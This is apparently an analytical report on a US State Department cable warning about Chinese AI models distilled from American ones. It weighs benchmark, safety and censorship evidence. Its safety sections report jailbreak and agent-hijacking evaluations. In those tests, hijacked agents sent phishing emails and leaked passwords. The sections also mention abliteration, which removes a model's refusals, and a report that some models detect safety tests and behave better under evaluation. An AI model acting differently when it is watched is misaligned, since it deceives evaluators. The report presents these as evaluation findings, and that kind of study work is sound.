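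The two purposes suit different audiences. The warning is for people who might use the models, such as a ministry looking for a cheap chatbot. Taken literally, it also covers Google's Gemini Flash, which is distilled from a proprietary American model. The department is unlikely to have meant that, and elsewhere the cable specifies "surreptitious, unauthorized" distillation. But a diplomat who used only the sentence about purpose would have left out the distinction Kratsios had drawn the day before.

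The second purpose refers to future steps that the department had not yet decided on or did not want to describe. "Outreach" suggests further conversations. "Follow-up" could mean anything from another meeting to a request that the other government stop buying from DeepSeek.

The sentence about Beijing shows that Washington had sent its embassy there a request to raise the matter with China, but not that anyone had yet delivered the message. The word "separate" does not establish whether the other posts had a demarche of their own to deliver or could raise distillation informally.

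### The two versions of the Reuters story

An early version of Satter's story and an updated one, both dated 24 April, quote the same five passages from the cable. The update adds a new statement from the Chinese embassy calling the allegations "groundless", DeepSeek's earlier denial about V3's training data, and the background that many governments had already barred their officials from using DeepSeek.

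Satter first wrote that the memo and the "follow-up cable" "promise to raise tensions" between the two countries, then changed this to "could well raise" in the update. The update also drops a sentence describing the cable as a sign that the administration was treating distillation seriously. It moves the cable's two purposes from the second paragraph to well below the embassy's reply, so a reader who stopped early would learn that American diplomats had a complaint to pass on but not that they were supposed to warn people about using the models.

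Newspapers around the world ran the story without seeing the cable, so ten newspapers with the same sentence about "security protocols" count as one source. *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), in Pakistan's Dawn, is the updated version of the story with light cuts and British spelling, even inside the quotations.

### From "allow" to "strip"

Two of the five quotations, about 60 of the 110 words, come almost directly from the memo. Kratsios wrote first that distilled models fall short of the original, then that they let foreign developers release products that seem comparable on certain benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The cable combines these points into one sentence and puts the shortfall last. The memo was warning American agency heads about cheap imitations. The new order suits the cable's foreign audience because it stresses to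 officials choosing a model that the imitation is worse than its test scores suggest.

Kratsios wrote in the memo that the campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they produce, which describes what distillers are able to do. In Reuters' account of the cable, the campaigns "deliberately strip" the protocols. That is a claim about what distillers actually do, and supporting it would require evidence about particular models.

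The difference may well come from the paraphrase. Satter's quotation begins at "deliberately" and matches the memo word for word from there, but the words before it are Satter's own. "Deliberately strip" could follow either "the campaigns" or "allow those actors to", and it fits the second better because people, not campaigns, act deliberately. At least one other outlet shortened the memo in the same way. In The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, Kratsios "says the actors also strip safety protocols". Most likely the cable repeated the memo's full sentence and Reuters dropped "allow". Only the cable's full text could settle this, and until then it would be unfair to hold the State Department to the stronger claim.

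### "Ideologically neutral and truth-seeking"

Both documents also warn that distillation can undo the mechanisms that keep AI models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This wording comes from an argument in American domestic politics. An executive order of January 2025 had called for AI development "free from ideological bias", according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

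Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* quotes the definitions. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December, the White House budget director extended the principles further into federal purchasing with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), addressed to every department and agency.

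These are rules for what the government buys. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said in the same order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The principles therefore do not require Claude or ChatGPT to be neutral when a company in Jakarta or Lisbon uses them. The sentence in the memo and the cable presupposes that American models have mechanisms that ensure neutrality.

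The Decoder argues that the administration wants American developers to build its own political message into their models in the name of neutrality, much as Beijing does with Chinese models. This overstates what the text says, because most of the definition of truth-seeking would suit any government. Still, the order singles out DEI, and Trump said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models "and neither do other countries". Chinese censorship, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised in February, would have been an easier argument for diplomats to make. The phrase about neutrality may be meant to cover censorship, but nothing quoted from the cable refers to it directly.

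### What is still unknown about the cable

The published passages do not show what the United States wanted other governments to do. They contain no request for a ban on DeepSeek, a change in procurement rules or help in closing down resellers. The rest of the cable may contain one. The State Department might also have left out any request on purpose to avoid a refusal, if it only wanted to prepare other governments for later steps.

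It is also unknown whether the department set a deadline or told posts to report the replies. Demarche instructions often include both, so the cable may have included them even if a news story does not mention them. Satter does not say whether diplomats received evidence to share, which would have mattered in a meeting with a sceptical technical official. The text of the message for Beijing is not public.

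### V4, the summit and the October truce

On the day of the cable, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its long-awaited new model. In its paper, the company compared V4 favourably with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and put it about three to six months behind the best models. According to Asia Times, DeepSeek trained V4 by having it attempt answers and then learn from ten "teacher" models. The word "distillation" is awkward because it applies to this openly described method but doesn't indicate whether any of the teachers was an American company's model.

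There is no sign that the State Department timed the cable to coincide with V4's release. The cable follows the memo so closely that officials probably prepared the two together. But the timing let journalists contrast Washington's warning that Chinese models depended on American ones with DeepSeek's adaptation of its new model to Huawei chips, which Satter took as a sign of China's growing autonomy.

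The United States and China had reached a truce in October 2025 that eased their long dispute over technology, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May, three weeks after the memo, according to The Next Web. Defense One expected the summit to cover chip export controls and the theft of intellectual property. Chan told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before the summit.

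The administration's actions fit that caution fairly well. It made a public accusation without naming a company, sent the names abroad in a cable it did not publish, and postponed any penalty. An administration that had not yet decided what penalty to impose would do the same, so the sequence alone does not prove that the summit was the reason for the restraint.

### A strongly worded letter or groundwork for penalties

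In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by the legal site Lawfare, compared the memo's promises to the "ineffective measures" that Washington had tried during twenty years of Chinese intellectual-property theft, and called the diplomatic message "a strongly worded letter". Uren thought the new measures reasonable and expected them to make some difference, but argued that Chinese laboratories have so much to gain from better models that they will work hard to get round whatever American companies do to stop them.

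Uren's main complaint is that the memo does not mention tighter export controls on chips, which Uren considers the most effective tool the United States has. The main example is V4. According to Uren, DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, lost much time and went back to Nvidia's, and it uses Huawei's chips only to run the finished model. If so, the launch was weaker evidence of autonomy than Satter suggested, and a shortage of good chips does slow Chinese developers down. Uren also cites a Chinese blogger's report that V4 handles only text because DeepSeek lacked computing power and cash.

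The administration had instead been loosening controls on chip exports. Three months earlier, Trump had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 22 April that no H200s had yet reached Chinese companies because they were struggling to get their own government's permission to buy. Uren concedes that there may have been "good political reasons" for leaving chips out of the memo, since a quarrel over them could have upset the summit.

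Just Security agrees that the April steps imposed no penalties but sees them as preparation for measures that would. Much of its argument concerns the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved on 22 April. If it became law, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted American models and those who had supplied their fraudulent accounts, and would publish a list of the offenders. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The president could also freeze their property under emergency economic powers.

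Under the bill the president may impose sanctions but does not have to, and the article treats this as a strength. A president who can delay a penalty, or drop it if the other side changes its behaviour, can use it to bargain, which would not be possible if sanctions were automatic. On this view, the vague promise to "explore a range of measures" is useful too, because Chinese companies can still avoid the harshest measures by giving up their false accounts.

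The weakness is that the threat of sanctions works only if people believe it. A president who may postpone sanctions to strike a bargain with DeepSeek may also postpone them to avoid tension at a summit, and then postpone them again. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* accepts that Washington's record on Chinese intellectual-property theft is "a fair warning". It also acknowledges that penalties would burden businesses at home. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to listed laboratories, and American firms that had built products on Chinese open-weight models would face difficult legal questions.

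The cable's stated second purpose, laying groundwork, matches the Just Security reading almost word for word. Fudan University, writing from the Chinese side, also expected the American campaign to lead to export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. By September the US government was publicly accusing six companies: the three in the cable, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Uren was right that the April measures would not frighten anyone on their own, but "a strongly worded letter" understates the cable, because the department said in it that it was preparing to do more.

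Washington most needs other governments' help with resellers of Claude accounts in third countries. It can put DeepSeek on the Entity List on its own, but it cannot shut down those resellers, and Just Security gives this as a main reason for involving allies. The known text of the cable is less useful for this purpose. Its stated warning concerns the use of distilled models, and none of the quoted passages mentions the resellers who make the distillation possible.

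## Whether the cable's warnings about distilled models are correct

In the passages of the cable that Reuters quoted, the State Department claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation match the originals only on selected benchmarks, lack the originals' safeguards, and have lost whatever kept the originals politically neutral. Outsiders cannot check these claims directly, because only DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax know how much output from American models went into their own. But testers can measure how the finished models behave, and researchers can distil small models themselves to see what gets lost.

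### Benchmarks the developer did not choose

According to the cable, as quoted in GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". At its strongest, this is a warning against trusting the scores a developer publishes. The developer chooses which results to release, and a model trained on a stronger model's answers may do well on questions like those it trained on and worse on others.

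The US government published a good test of the claim a week after the cable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. It had committed itself to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on two of them, because their questions are not public. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. Seven of the nine results, in percent:

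| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| Expert scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, not public) | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
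| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | no result | 79 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 (estimate) | 46 | 32 | 71 |

V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at mathematics and came within five points of it at fixing faults in public software projects. It was 14 to 17 points behind Opus on the two non-public tests and the hacking puzzles. DeepSeek's published results made V4 look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In its paper, DeepSeek placed V4 three to six months behind the best models, a wider gap than its score table suggested.

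CAISI bases its estimate on a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

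CAISI has an interest in the outcome. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set up V4 properly, and it published the scores on which V4 did better.

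The results for GPT-5.4 mini fit poorly with the State Department's explanation. The model, a cheap one made by OpenAI itself, has nearly the same pattern of high and low scores as V4. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from its larger ones. Cheaper models may simply do worse on unfamiliar tasks, regardless of who owns the model they were distilled from.

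The "fraction of the cost" claim is correct, though the size of the saving depends on which models are compared. Across seven benchmarks, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, and it was cheaper on five. The saving is much larger against a large American model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of hacking tasks that both V4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved every time. At list prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28.

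### Kimi K3 and the cyber gap

Moonshot's models have a similar profile. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on problems from university-run mathematics competitions, slightly above GPT-5, but 40% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

Its successor, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026. The British and American institutes tested only its hacking ability, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the best American models averaged 76% and took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, which K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a company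 network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. An ordinary customer would not get that performance, so the comparison overstates the difference between what a foreign buyer can get from American and Chinese models.

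The lag is also short. On a set of 70 short hacking tasks, UK AISI found V4 comparable with an American model released five months earlier. Across the open-weight models it tested in 2026, it measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this only five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is a little longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's model level with the best closed models of six to seven months before.

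The State Department was right that these models fall short of the best American models and that public benchmarks can hide the gap. None of these evaluations was a study of MiniMax, whose campaign was by far the largest of the three that Anthropic described.

### What a student fails to learn

Whether distillation causes the shortfall is harder to establish. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI gives the scores:

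| Model | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored almost a third lower on the science questions, so someone who published only the MATH scores could present the two models as nearly equal. Epoch AI says that distilled models are more likely to be good at particular benchmarks than good in general, and that OpenAI's mini models often do badly on tasks that require recalling many facts. Lee, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that heavy distillation makes models more alike and less able to handle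 complex or novel tasks.

Benchmark skill, however, passes easily from teacher to student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students gained some of it by training only on number sequences generated by the teacher.

This evidence fits the cable's warnings, but it also fits other explanations. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, points out that Chinese models do relatively well at science and software and relatively badly at abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a company with few chips if it used its chips to train models in skills it can sell.

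The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be strong at programming but weak at exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. This is plausible, though Moonshot may also just not have trained K3 much on hacking. But Z.ai, which the September advisory also accuses of distillation, had a model that could build exploits two months later, so the filters are at most a temporary obstacle.

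### Harmful requests and hijacked agents

The claim about "security protocols" covers at least two kinds of protection. The first is refusing to help with something like a cyberattack. The second is resisting hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document and an AI agent (a model that uses software tools on someone's behalf) follows them instead of the user's instructions.

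The worst results are for DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI tested three, and the most secure, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' passwords.

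More recent results are mixed. UK AISI found that V4 occasionally refused hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detail, though the cable is not known to have mentioned Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, though attacks that CAISI developed for each model succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models. But it never refused to build an exploit step by step when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got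 past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat that test.

These figures may make the models look better than they are. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated, and a model that can do this may behave better in tests than in use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, including all three in the cable, and found that the companies had published safety results for only 31, as China Economic Review (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. The companies may run tests and keep the results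 private.

### Who removes the safeguards

Stripping a model's safeguards implies a decision to remove them, for example by deleting every refusal from the training data or training the model until it stops refusing. Tests of a finished model can show that its safeguards are weak, but not that anyone decided to remove them, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI reports such a decision. GLM-5.2's refusals are evidence against the idea that Chinese developers routinely remove safeguards.

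Distillers cannot strip out some American safeguards because those safeguards are not part of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate filters on their own servers to check requests and answers, and a distiller who collects Claude's answers does not get a copy of the filters. Only the refusals that Anthropic trained into Claude itself could carry over, and there is good evidence that they mostly do not.

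A developer who asks Claude 100,000 questions about programming will collect almost no refusals, so a student model trained on the answers will see many examples of helping and almost none of declining. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, researchers built teacher models that refused requests containing a hidden trigger. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger appeared, but students trained on their text learned little of this behavior. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot see, learned much more of it.

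Distillation can also weaken refusals that the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that this happened in several families of models even when the distillation tasks were entirely harmless. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to try to make them harder to jailbreak, but all three became easier to jailbreak. For Qwen3-8B, the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, compared with 3.1% for the teacher.

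*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports the most dramatic loss of safety. The researchers trained a Llama model on the answers of Meditron, a medical model, then gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron, the original Llama and the distilled model. Meditron failed to refuse 14% of them, the original Llama 78% and the distilled model 94%. On a separate measure, Meditron gave unsafe output to 66% of the requests, the original Llama to 46% and the distilled model to 86%. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because it is hard to see how Meditron could have refused most of the requests and also given unsafe output to two thirds of them.

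Some measures improve or worsen only slightly in distilled models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models protected private information much better than ordinary models, leaking it 50% of the time under one kind of attack, compared with 97%. Toxic output in reply to harmless prompts rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%. A developer can also repair the damage. *DART* (2026) found that a teacher's safety did not carry over to its student automatically, but after a further stage of auditing and repair, the student was more accurate and less toxic than the model it started from.

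The experiments with stated model sizes used student models of about eight billion parameters, and several trained only a small set of added parameters. V4 and Kimi K3 went through far more training of their own, so their safety depends largely on how much safety training their developers chose to add. "Neglected to rebuild" would describe the evidence better than "deliberately strip".

Users can remove safeguards too. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it or use abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress refusals. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. Any other open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, can be modified in the same way. The White House memo's milder wording is that distillation "allows" actors to strip safeguards. That is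 correct if it refers to removal by users, but the removal is possible because the weights are published.

### Censorship and state narratives

Chinese models do repeat Chinese government positions more often than American models do. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Although the fourfold difference sounds alarming, the English rate is still low.

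CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and measured the share of the party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Other Chinese developers' models behave similarly. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Alibaba's Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

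The weakest of the State Department's three claims is that distillation caused the loss of neutrality. A student model tends to pick up its teacher's broad traits, so a model that learned from Claude should move towards Claude's account of Tiananmen. Something else must then have moved it back. The differences between languages also suggest another cause. If distillation reduced a model's neutrality in general, its Spanish answers should be less neutral too, but the bias is concentrated in Chinese, the language that China's censors read.

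A year before the cable, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) gave a simpler explanation, which is that DeepSeek's model censors and manipulates information "pursuant to Chinese law". A developer in Hangzhou has to follow that law whether it gets its training data from Claude or writes it by hand.

Distillation may have helped with the censorship in one case. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek trained its models on harmless versions of sensitive questions that Claude had written. If it did, DeepSeek used an American model to carry out a policy it already had.

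The evidence is better that distillation makes models more likely to agree with stereotypes, which is another kind of bias. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, distilled models did so in 10.5% of answers to harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary models. This result is relevant to the neutrality of any distilled model, including those American companies make for their own customers.

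### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, including patents, company disclosures, job advertisements, government documents and papers like the Shanghai one. Its November 2026 report, reprinted in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A group from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

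The documents contain no instruction from Beijing to distil American models. Eight government agencies supported distillation in a manufacturing policy in January 2026, but as a general technique for making models cheaper to run. The review is good evidence that the practice is common. It is much weaker evidence of how much the practice contributed to the best Chinese models, since the projects just mentioned produced small or specialised models and none came from the three companies in the cable.

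Sources quoted by Reuters disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official familiar with talks between American and Chinese regulators in July said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each had an obvious reason to favor one side.

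CNAS makes the best public case for the official's view, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for the accused companies, which are competent and compete fiercely, to put such effort into something that did not benefit them. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has only a small industry supplying expert-written training data, so companies must get some of it elsewhere. These are reasonable inferences, but a company's willingness to pay for Claude's answers shows only that they are worth more to it than they cost, which is little compared with the cost of chips.

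*Keeping up with the GPTs* tries to estimate how much distillation helps. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI compares three ways for poorer laboratories to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. On evidence it calls patchy, it finds the third most convincing and guesses that training on outputs could make computing power several times as effective. If the factor were three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold. Distillation could then be the largest single help Chinese developers get, but they would still have to do most of the work themselves.

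Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks the benefit is smaller and falling. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to make a negligible difference to V4. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had enough traffic to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. But the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace a model's own attempts at problems.

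Lambert expanded on this point in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3. He argued that answers from a stronger model are most useful for getting started in a new field, such as research physics, but that much work remains after that, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect K3, which contradicts the accusation Michael Kratsios made against Moonshot in July.

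*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access to American models' answers would not hamper Chinese laboratories much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have huge stores of data from their own customers. If so, the companies named in the cable, which are independent, would be hurt most.

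Nobody can settle by experiment how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. According to CNAS, that would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. A single attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The official's premise that the gap is narrowing is also uncertain. UK AISI found it narrowing in hacking, but CAISI's overall measure shows a fairly steady US lead of eight months. The evidence supports the claim that distillation has been an important help to some Chinese developers, but not that it is the main reason for their progress. The joint House report goes too far in finding that "much of" this apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities.

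### What a foreign buyer has at stake

If DeepSeek had bought a licence from OpenAI and Anthropic for every answer it trained on, V4 would have the same weights, and so the same scores, refusals and answers about Taiwan. How a developer got its training data matters a great deal to the American companies whose terms it broke, but it has almost no effect on how the model will perform in a ministry in Nairobi. OpenAI also has reason to complain about low prices, but they make the model more attractive to the ministry.

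The ministry does have reason to care about some of the cable's warnings. It should test V4 on its own work, since DeepSeek's published scores overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks. If it wants an agent that reads incoming email, the hijacking results matter more than anything else in the cable. It would need figures for the exact model it plans to use, because GLM-5.2 did much better than R1-0528. Censorship would be a serious defect in a Chinese-language service for schools in Singapore but a minor one in a Spanish-language tax helpline.

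A model that helps with cyberattacks mostly endangers people who don't use it. The joint House report describes a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek in government offices would not have prevented these break-ins.

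## How host governments responded

No host government appears to have responded publicly to the cable. No ministry statement, parliamentary reply or remark to a reporter has surfaced in English, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The record is less complete for India, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Canada and the Gulf states, where a minister's comment in a local newspaper could have gone unnoticed abroad.

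Host governments' public silence is poor evidence of what they told American diplomats, because officials normally keep replies to a demarche confidential. But a government that wanted to support Washington openly could easily have issued a short statement, and apparently none did.

Many governments had taken a position on DeepSeek long before April 2026, so what they did after the cable is better evidence of whether it changed anything.

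### The 2025 restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025:

| Government | Date in 2025 | What it restricted | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Late January | DeepSeek's service, nationwide | Handling of personal data |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Use by public bodies | Leaks of sensitive data to Beijing |
| Australia | 4 February | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal systems and devices | Security risk |
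| South Korea, several ministries | 5 and 6 February | Access from ministry computers | Collection of user data |
| South Korea, privacy regulator | Later in February | New downloads of the app | Excessive data collection; unclear transfers to third parties |

Italy's privacy regulator gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain how its chatbot complied with European data-protection law (Lim, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, 2025). Ireland asked the company for details without blocking it. Taiwan's digital ministry banned government agencies from using DeepSeek (DW, *台湾数位发展部禁止公务机关使用DeepSeek*, 2025, in Chinese). The ministry treated DeepSeek as a Chinese technology product whose leaks could threaten national security.

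Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on advice from its intelligence agencies. Stephanie Foster, head of the Home Affairs department, wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk to the Australian Government", as quoted in Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025). Federal bodies had to find and remove it. The ban did not apply to the public, and SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices* reported that the two public broadcasters and the national broadband company would be exempt.

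South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek, and the finance and environment ministries followed a day later, according to ThePrint's *South Korea to restrict access to Chinese AI DeepSeek over data concerns*. The unification ministry, which handles relations with North Korea, had since 2023 forbidden staff to enter undisclosed official data into any generative AI, American or Chinese. The privacy regulator later halted downloads, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* describes, but the company's website remained accessible.

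None of these governments gave distillation as a reason, though the accusation was already in the news. At a Senate hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for US commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology. OpenAI's suspicions became public at about the same time. In its story about the cable, which Dawn carried, Reuters also gives data privacy as the reason many Western and some Asian governments had banned officials from using DeepSeek.

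The law probably explains some of this. Italy's regulator enforces rules on personal data, and DeepSeek would not harm the data of anyone in Italy by breaking OpenAI's terms of use. A security agency can act on the risk that a civil servant will send a confidential document to a server in China, but it has a weaker case for acting on a commercial dispute between two foreign companies. The governments may therefore have believed the accusation but had no use for it.

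The restrictions also mostly covered a service rather than the models behind it. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* applied Australia's federal ban to the state's own agencies. It exempted open-source models, on conditions that include running the model locally and having its entire codebase open to inspection. The exemption is consistent with a ban meant to protect data, because a local copy of R1 need not send any data to China. But it is unclear whether "entire codebase" includes the code used in training, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. If it does, a downloaded DeepSeek model might not qualify.

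The State Department's complaint applies to the Melbourne copy as much as to DeepSeek's own app, since the weights are the same. A government that accepted the complaint would need a different kind of rule, one requiring its agencies to ask how a developer trained a model before running the model on their own machines. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since only the developer knows the answer. It would also cover all three companies in the cable, whereas the 2025 measures were mostly about DeepSeek.

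### Restrictions and testing after April 2026

No government outside the United States appears to have adopted such a rule, or to have restricted a Chinese model because of distillation since April 2026. The US government banned DeepSeek from its own agencies only in October, nearly six months after the cable (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). When American diplomats were warning foreign ministries about Chinese models in April, only some American bodies, including NASA and the Navy, had blocked the chatbot. They had done so in early 2025, on the same security and privacy grounds that others cited.

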